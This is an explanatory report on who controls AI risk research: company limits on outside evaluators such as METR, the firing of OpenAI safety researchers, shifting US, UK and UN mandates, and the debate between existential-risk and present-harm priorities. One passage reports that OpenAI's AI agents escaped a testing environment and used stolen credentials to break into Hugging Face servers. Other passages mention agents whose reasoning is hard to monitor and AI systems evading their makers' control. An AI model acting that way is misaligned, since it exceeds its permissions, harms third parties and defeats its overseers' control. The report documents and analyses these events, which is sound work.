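The terms of such reviews were in dispute throughout the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said much the same. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

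Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. But a contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and the company may be the one deciding what is confidential.

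On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR still has no access to customer data or the design of the models. This excludes much of what a researcher on present harms would want, though customers have good reason to want their conversations kept private.

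Most evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Building trust before sharing confidential information is reasonable, but the company being reviewed also decides whether a reviewer gets more access, so a new evaluator has an incentive to avoid giving offence in its first report.

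Evaluators also need insiders who can tell them where to look. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's main technical contact. According to *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), a summary of Reuters' reporting by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report while it was being prepared and removed non-public information, though the researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same.

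About a month after the report appeared, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and had implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both men.

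OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", that many of its researchers worked productively with outside groups, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement.

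The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have a record of a serious violation that it hasn't released, since employers often keep such matters private. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers told the company's safety committees the firings had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules may have fewer such conversations. Google also cited confidential material when it dismissed Mitchell, who worked on present harms, and outsiders couldn't check that charge either.

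### Which reasons justify which limits

Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for restricting publication. Protecting trade secrets justifies cutting details that would help a competitor build something, or delaying a paper that consists mostly of such details, but it rarely justifies suppressing a finding about harm. For example, a competitor learns nothing about how to build a better hiring tool from an audit showing that an existing one rejects qualified women.

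METR's study of acceleration is a harder case, because the causes of the speed-up are both evidence for the risk and a guide to repeating it. McCandlish wrote that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive, but also that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, though it comes from a company that profits from the secrecy. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the redacted passages and report whether they support METR's conclusions. The public would still have to trust the result, but it would be relying on two organisations instead of one.

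Security can justify withholding information for longer, for example about a flaw that attackers could use before engineers fix it, or about findings that are hazardous in themselves. It usually justifies withholding only particular details, and only for a limited time. Concern for quality justifies asking experts to criticise a draft, provided they are as hard on optimistic claims as on pessimistic ones. If the former OpenAI researcher is right that optimistic claims were held to a lower standard, the reviewers must have been protecting something besides quality.

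The remaining motive is reputation. Most companies would rather not pay for research that embarrasses them, but their reluctance does limited damage when other people can do the same research. Bender and McMillan-Major could publish their criticism of language models without Google because the argument didn't require access to Google's systems. But nobody outside Anthropic could have found the weaknesses in its internal monitoring without the company's help. A company that refuses to support research in order to protect its image therefore does the most harm when it holds the only evidence, whether about bias in a product or about agents that escape their tests.

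More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation by AI companies. For now, evaluators can get these only through contracts with the companies, which can choose evaluators who accept less.

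## How governments set which AI risks public research covers

A government can pay for studies that companies and private donors won't support, and its own staff can test AI models that outside researchers never see. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men. Nobody has forbidden the study, but if ministers have given the national AI institute a mandate, or official purpose, that covers only weapons and crime, its staff won't run it. The team might join the institute as an outside partner, but it would first have to sign a research agreement that sets out which skills partners should bring and what they may say in public. If the team applies for a grant, the funding agency's conditions determine whether the proposal is eligible. If the team finds money elsewhere and publishes, ministers may still never hear of the result, because the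 official scientific reports they read cover only the risks within an agreed scope.

### A new agreement for NIST's partners

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards. It housed the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023, and ran a consortium of outside organisations that worked with the institute. Each consortium member signs a cooperative research agreement.

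In early March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, NIST sent members a new version of their agreement. WIRED first reported the change, and Smith (2025) later summarised it. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The previous agreement had encouraged members to look for discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly related to gender, race, age and economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

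Accounts differ on how far the change went. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, which would come close to banning the topics. Smith described only a change to a list of skills. NIST's invitation to new members, last updated in October 2026, fits Smith's account. It lists expertise in data documentation, measurement, governance, security vulnerabilities, explainability and economic analysis, among other areas, but omits the three terms. It also omits red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and socio-technical methods, both of which NIST had asked for in 2023.

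NIST's list of skills doesn't limit which topics members can study. A fairness specialist could join as an expert in testing and evaluation, which NIST still wants, and compare a model's error rates for men and women. But a university would probably put forward someone with a different specialty.

The new agreement also changed the kind of bias that members were supposed to reduce. The old one covered systems that treat some groups worse than others. The new one refers to "ideological bias", a term from a January 2025 executive order that called for AI systems free from such bias or "engineered social agendas". A model's political slant is reasonable to study, but a test for it won't detect that a hiring tool ranks women too low. Under the new wording, a researcher who corrected the tool could be accused of engineering a social agenda.

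Trump gave his reasons more bluntly that July, when he signed an order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues truth, fairness and strict impartiality (Michigan Public, 2025). The order restricts purchases, not research, but *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the campaign against ideological bias had already begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April. NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

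### From safety institute to CAISSI

On 3 June 2025 the U.S. commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "pro-innovation, pro-science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick gave as his reason that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted by MeriTalk. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, as NIST (2025) told its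 advisory committee that month.

The word "demonstrable" doesn't explain that list well. Researchers have repeatedly documented discrimination by AI systems, including the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, while nobody has yet caused a pandemic with a chatbot's help. Weapons and cyberattacks more plausibly belong on a short list because they could do great damage, or because other countries might use them against the United States. Loss of control, which many safety researchers consider the gravest danger, wasn't among Lutnick's examples, though the words "such as" left room for it. It also wasn't named among the centre's five focus areas in March 2026. NIST (2026) listed these as spreading AI through the US economy, making other countries receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying US systems securely, and protecting them from adversaries.

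Officials dropped the word "safety" along with the word "fairness", and they kept the dangers that security agencies already deal with, so the change did not simply favour existential risk over present harms.

In late September 2026 Trump ordered executive departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, and CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order gave the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law, though officials had 60 days to develop a possible new definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, but a federal invitation to work on "super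 intelligence security vulnerabilities" may be about an ordinary chatbot. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use "AI".

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April lasted days, and the next one resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

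Two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had cited a report by the news site The Information about a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. Some people think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

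Publication has not stopped altogether. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in making a weapon. Other researchers can use the guide to measure uplift, but they can't learn from it how a particular model performed. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out in September.

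Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The secrecy is equally inconvenient for researchers who worry about losing control of AI, because they can't check whether the government tests for it.

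Yet the government has become more interested in dangerous AI systems during 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two June directives as a turn toward caution after a period when technology firms were left relatively free to act as they chose. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" and then set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose work is supposed to include cybersecurity, biosecurity and the way companies report breaches. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on incidents that include harm from a system's malfunctions and unintended actions as well as from misuse. Much of safety research concerns accidents of this kind, which the government has put back on its agenda without using the word "safety".

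### The relaunched consortium

NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026 because the group had "newly expanded goals" that included AI innovation and adoption. The National (2026) reports that NIST also considered the change necessary to carry out Trump's AI action plan.

The work has changed less than the name. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes six task groups and says that much of the earlier work will continue. One group restarts the old one on chemical and biological security. Another, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. It is working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Public money is therefore still available for research on AI misinformation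 that might mislead intelligence analysts.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment to their agreements. Under the amendment, a member may describe the consortium publicly only in fixed wording, which says that it is working with NIST to establish a new science of measurement. NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" if a member goes further. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but should send NIST a draft of any opinion piece for clearance before publishing it.

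Some of this rule has an ordinary explanation, since a company could otherwise present its membership as a government endorsement of its products. But a sentence forbidding such claims would have been enough. As written, the rule would apparently require a university to get clearance before arguing in a newspaper that the consortium neglects racial bias or loss of control, though the university could still study either one.

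### Grants and the misinformation exclusion

The National Science Foundation (NSF) reaches far more academics than the consortium does, because it funds research across science and engineering. On 18 April 2025 it published a new statement of priorities and began cancelling grants that did not fit them, including grants for work on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Senator Ted Cruz had already compiled a list of 3,483 NSF projects he considered questionable (The New York Times, 2025).

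NSF (2025) says it will not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or malinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech in a way that "advances a preferred narrative". NSF bases this policy on an executive order that Trump signed on his first day back in office. In the order, which Eos quotes, Trump accuses the previous government of infringing speech rights "under the guise of combatting" misinformation.

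The concern has some basis, because a program that finds false posts can also find unwelcome ones, and a government that pays for the program shares responsibility for how officials use it. But the exclusion covers much more than such programs, since almost any finding about false beliefs could be used to suppress someone's speech. Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University lost a grant, according to The New York Times, for research on encouraging social media users to verify the sources of their own posts, even though this approach would not have removed anyone's posts.

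NSF's policy on research about particular groups is harder to interpret. Projects whose impact is limited to people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, "do not effectuate NSF priorities". But researchers may study such groups when the characteristic is intrinsic to the question, the project isn't about widening participation in science, and it would fill an important gap in knowledge. NSF gives the example of technology to assist people with disabilities. A study of whether triage software ranks Black patients too low seems to meet all three conditions, because it requires recording patients' race. A cautious official might still decide that only Black patients would benefit and reject the study.

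Applicants can't settle such doubts by asking which words to avoid, because NSF says it has no list. It returns proposals that don't match its priorities without completing the review, sometimes after outside experts have written their assessments. Researchers whose grants it ended for this reason can't appeal to the agency, because NSF says it isn't alleging any fault and so there is nothing to dispute. As with company reviews of draft papers, a vague rule and no appeal will lead some researchers to choose safer subjects.

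The courts have reversed some of the cancellations. On 23 June 2025 a federal court in northern California issued a preliminary injunction ordering NSF to reinstate grants that University of California researchers had lost through a form letter. By the end of the month NSF was restoring 114 awards at 45 institutions. The awards kept their original end dates, so researchers who needed to make up the lost weeks had to request an extension.

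The injunction did not help Van Alstyne, because he worked elsewhere. It required NSF to restore existing awards but not to accept new proposals on the same subjects. Because it was preliminary, it would last only while the case continued and did not decide whether the cancellations were lawful. NSF kept the April priorities in its guidance when it updated the page on 30 July 2025.

### The risk framework and the school guidance

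NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan also directed agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Brookings, a research institute in Washington, said this sounded like top-down censorship.

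More than a year later, the old text is still in place, though NIST says on the framework's page that a revised version is in progress. The current text lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The instruction doesn't mention fairness or bias by name, so NIST could comply with its wording and leave that passage unchanged. Neither version of the framework funds research, but people who run AI systems use it to decide which risks to look for, and a risk missing from it is less likely to be measured.

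In December 2026 the Department of Education rescinded its 2024 guidance on AI and discrimination in schools, which is still online but marked as rescinded. The guidance described cases that the department's civil rights office might investigate, such as grading software that gives worse feedback to pupils who are learning English. Education Week's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026) reports that the department called the cases "highly speculative", said some were not based on real complaints, and said they seemed contrived to frighten schools away from the technology. Punya Mishra, who studies AI bias at Arizona State University, replied that some of the examples, including those on grading, are based on research.

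Critics of existential risk make almost the same charge, that frightening stories about things that haven't happened distract from how people really use AI. Here officials made it about a present harm. The charge doesn't show whether the harm is likely in either case, and the department would have needed to answer the research Mishra mentions.

### Britain's change of name

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body of its kind, in November 2023. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such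 as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on understanding the most serious risks from the technology. The government is ranking risks by severity, which is a more candid reason for the exclusion than Lutnick's "demonstrable" because it doesn't imply that bias is unproven. But the ranking assumes that the total harm from bias, across everyone it affects, is less serious than fraud.

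How much changed is disputed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). Kyle also said the work would not change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But when the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised that the institute would explore every kind of risk, from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Hogarth may be right about what the staff mostly did. The government had still withdrawn part of a public promise, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned".

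The renamed institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, took this as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military uses of the most advanced AI. AI Now argued that such systems can themselves endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

Loss of control stayed within the British mandate. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited the first *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. It said the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. British researchers who study whether AI agents can escape human control can therefore work for a well-funded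 public institute, while those who study biased hiring software have to find work elsewhere.

### What the international reports cover

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research for governments rather than funding experiments, so its scope affects which findings officials are likely to see together.

The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and included risks that concern each side of the dispute. It discussed fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Bias had its own section, alongside sections on unreliability and loss of control. The last group of risks included job losses, market concentration, environmental damage, and threats to privacy and copyright.

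The second edition, published in February 2026, focused on what it called emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. It still covered criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, unreliability, loss of control and effects on jobs, and it added a section on risks to human autonomy. It dropped its separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the environment. The narrower scope was partly meant to complement broader efforts, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

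The UN General Assembly created that panel in August 2025. Its 40 members assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which can include both discrimination and extinction. But the Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain, so it can discuss a terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a pathogen but not an army's use of AI to choose bombing targets. Military AI is a present harm and could also cause a catastrophe if it led to nuclear war, so the exclusion leaves out risks that concern both camps.

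Dividing the work this way is sensible if the second body covers what the first leaves out. The UN panel could cover bias, privacy and the environment, but neither report covers military uses.

| Decision | Risks added or kept | Risks removed or left out | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, risks from the models themselves | Bias, freedom of speech | Focus on the most serious risks |
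| NIST agreement, March 2025 | "Ideological bias" | Safety, responsible AI and fairness as listed skills | Human flourishing and competitiveness |
| NSF priorities, April 2025 | None | Combating misinformation; some projects limited to particular groups | Free speech; opportunities for all Americans |
| US institute, June 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign influence | Bias and loss of control not named | Demonstrable risks; ending "censorship and regulations" |
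| US risk framework, July 2025 (revision unfinished) | None | References to misinformation, diversity and climate change | Removing ideological bias |
| UN panel, August 2025 | Risks and opportunities of civilian AI | Military uses | Civilian mandate |
| International report, February 2026 | Human autonomy | Separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and environment | Focus on emerging risks |

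### Losing public money

None of these decisions makes it illegal to study a risk. Van Alstyne can continue his research if a foundation pays for it, and American universities can still publish papers on AI fairness. The consortium's publicity rule restricts only what members say about the consortium. But for government employees, a lack of funds has nearly the same effect as a ban. A scientist at the British institute can't spend the working week studying biased hiring software, even though doing so is legal.

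Researchers without government funding depend on other funders. A researcher on loss of control who gets nothing from CAISSI can apply to the private donors who fund AI safety. No comparable group of donors is known to fund research on misinformation, and social media companies are unlikely to fund it.

An elected government also has a better claim than a private donor to choose priorities for public money, because voters can remove it. That claim is strongest when officials choose between topics openly and give reasons that others can check, as the British government did with its ranking by severity. It is weaker when they object to what the research might conclude. Under the NSF's rule, an official has to judge whether a project could help to advance a "preferred narrative", which means guessing what the researchers will find and how somebody might use it.

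## The arguments for putting one kind of risk first

When the British government told its AI institute to leave bias aside, it said that other risks were more serious. Researchers disagree about which risks are more serious and how to judge this. Those who put existential risk first usually multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability, while those who prioritize present harms care more about who is already suffering and which company or agency is responsible.

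### The expected-value argument

The best-known statements of the case for existential risk come from two Oxford philosophers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that reducing it should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Toby Ord argued in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that it should be society's top priority, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Both wrote about existential risks of every kind. Applied to AI, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

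1. Scale: human extinction would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people.
2. Probability: the chance that AI will cause it this century is too high to ignore.
3. Neglect: few people work on the problem, so an extra project is likely to matter more than it would in a crowded field.
4. Tractability: research and policy can reduce the chance.
5. Future generations: extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, and those lives count as much as present ones.
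6. Therefore, people who want to do as much good as possible should put existential risk from AI first.

Only longtermists need the premise about future generations. Other people can reach the same conclusion without it if the remaining numbers are large enough.

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He put the chance that unaligned AI (AI that doesn't act as people intend) would cause such a catastrophe at about one in ten, and the chance that nuclear war would end humanity at one in a thousand. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for all causes this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but relied heavily on subjective judgement.

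Bostrom's evidence of neglect was a 2012 search of an academic database, which found fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. He thought this was partly because a country that pays to make the world safer gets only a small share of the benefit, and most of the people who would gain haven't been born and can't contribute. The claim of neglect is now weaker for AI, since staff at one funder expected about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. Bostrom made less of a case for tractability, writing that the problem of minimising existential risk "has no known solution" and that perhaps the most cost-effective step was to pay for more analysis.

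To explain why future generations matter so much, he borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and human history might continue for a billion years.

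Bostrom calculated that if Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten million billion) have yet to live. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. This assumes that a life has the same value whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks there is no moral reason to create happy people would reject that assumption and leave most of the 10<sup>16</sup> out of the calculation.

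### Counting only people now alive

The argument is easier to test if we leave out future generations. Suppose a research project would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average if the gamble could be repeated many times. A rival project would save 10,000 people for certain. The extinction project looks eight times better, and it would still equal its rival if it cut the risk by only 1.25 in a million.

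*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets could save a life. At that price, saving 10,000 people costs $50 million, and the $1 billion expected for AI grants in 2026 could save 200,000. The table shows how much of the danger from AI each sum would have to remove to do as well as the nets.

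| Chance that AI causes extinction | Share $50 million must remove | Share $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1/80,000 | 1/4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/800 | 1/40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/80 | 1/4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

If Ord's figure is about right, the case for spending to prevent extinction looks strong even to someone who cares nothing for future generations. If the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand, a single year's grants would have to remove a quarter of the risk for that case to hold. If it is one in a million, even removing all of the risk would save only 8,000 lives in expectation.

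Nobody can measure which row is correct, or what share of the danger a project removes. Researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but they can't compare our world with one in which AI safety is unfunded.

The comparison with mosquito nets is also awkward for people who study present harms from AI. Few of their projects are likely to save lives as cheaply as nets do, and many of the harms they study aren't deaths. Someone has to decide how many weeks in jail are as bad as a death before the calculation can include a man jailed for a week because of a software error.

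### Objections to the numbers

Even people who give probabilities don't always trust them. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within 20 years at 20 per cent, but Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he called such numbers "gut feelings". In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a reader of Ord's book pointed out that when an estimate is already high, as with Ord's one in ten for AI, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

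Bostrom answers that a risk may be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty. Reassuring studies can also be wrong. Suppose a study estimates a risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the risk is one in a thousand when the study is mistaken, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the study's estimate.

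This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unmeasured risk as zero. But it doesn't help anyone judge whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the decision can depend on the difference.

Safety research might also have no effect or make things worse. Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) accused effective altruism of driving the field's research agenda and creating a race to proliferate harmful systems. Bostrom himself warned that clumsy attempts to prevent existential risk could increase it, for instance if governments used speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies.

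The earlier result can reverse if the extinction project might raise the risk instead of cutting it. Suppose the project cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 if it goes well and raises it by the same amount if it goes badly. With a 60 per cent chance of going well, it cuts the risk by 2 in a million on average, which saves 16,000 lives, compared with 10,000 for the rival project. With a 55 per cent chance, it saves only 8,000. Few people could confidently say whether the right figure was 55 or 60. Supporters can partly answer this objection by favouring projects with little obvious potential to do harm, such as tests of whether a company's monitoring works, over projects that also make AI more capable.

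### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument and criticises their arithmetic. He thinks they make three mistakes that together inflate their estimates of the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a tiny cut in risk applies to the whole of humanity's future. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to bring the risk in every century down to about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than common estimates for the present century. Even a tiny cut in the total risk therefore requires enormous cuts in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can do much about.

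Longtermists also tend to ignore background risk, the danger from everything other than the threat they are trying to reduce. The more dangerous the future is, the less anyone gains by making one century safer, because people who escape a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about four more centuries, and Bostrom's estimate of ten million billion future lives falls to about four billion.

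Thorstad shows the effect using Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's model of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. In their most favourable version, each extra year of human life cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the money would reduce risk only in the present century, it rose to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost of a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100.

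The third mistake is assuming that the future population will be as large as the Earth, or even the galaxy, could support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and many rich countries have long had too few births to keep their populations steady. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

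Longtermists have two replies. The first is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, so getting humanity through this century would secure a very long future. The second is that population forecasts spanning centuries are uncertain, and even a one in a thousand chance of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people adds more than 300 times as many expected lives as Geruso and Spears's highest projection. But the second reply again depends entirely on an unlikely outcome, and Thorstad mentions decision theories under which people may reasonably refuse to base their choices on one.

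His corrections barely affect the calculation that counts only people now alive, since it doesn't depend on assumptions about later centuries or future births. But they weaken the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else so heavily that the exact probabilities hardly matter.

### Victims, evidence and responsibility

Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail because a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a man who had stolen purses. Reid had never visited the state where the thefts took place. The Boston Globe printed his photograph in 2023 beside an essay on AI risk by Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini.

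A case like Reid's supports putting present harms first because he is an identifiable victim who already has a claim against the particular people who wronged him. He can ask for an apology, compensation and a change in police practice. Nobody yet has a claim arising from a catastrophe that may never happen. The eight billion people in the extinction calculation also have names, and knowing Reid's doesn't make his suffering worse than that of an unknown person.

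Researchers can also test for present harms. Rumman Chowdhury's ethics team at Twitter found that the company's picture-cropping software focused more on the faces of white women than on those of people of colour, according to Rolling Stone. Anyone with access could run the same pictures through a new version and see whether the difference remained. Such tests let researchers correct their mistakes, while a wrong theory about superintelligence might go uncorrected for decades.

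But a harm that is easy to study may be smaller than one that is hard to study. Bostrom feared that too much of any new money for existential risk would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. Good evidence makes a finding about bias in software more trustworthy and a project on bias more likely to succeed. Whether these advantages outweigh a difference in scale depends on the same disputed probabilities.

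People who argue from justice object that adding up expected losses takes no account of who caused them or who has already suffered most. They think society owes something to people who are harmed by AI and get few of its benefits, even if the effort spent helping them would prevent a larger expected loss elsewhere. Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics told Rolling Stone that some groups become the "guinea pigs" for new technology or the cheap labour behind it. Thorstad lists a related reply to longtermists, which is that pressing duties such as repairing past wrongs come before duties to improve the far future.

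This argument seems right about what the police and the software's makers owe Reid. It is less clear what the argument requires of a foundation that had no part in his arrest. Extinction would also be unjust, because it would kill billions of people who had no say in how companies built AI, including those present systems treat worst.

The argument from accountability fits AI research better, since researchers can help establish who is responsible. One of Gangadharan's colleagues interviewed an older Black woman, identified by the pseudonym Mellow, after a computer system for allocating housing in Los Angeles had scored her as ineligible. Her appeals failed until she cornered a city official at a public event and got a review. Research on such systems can help people like Mellow contest decisions without relying on luck, and it can give courts and regulators evidence against existing firms.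 Nobody can sue a company for a catastrophe it hasn't caused, though a regulator can make it take precautions.

### Gebru and Torres on longtermism

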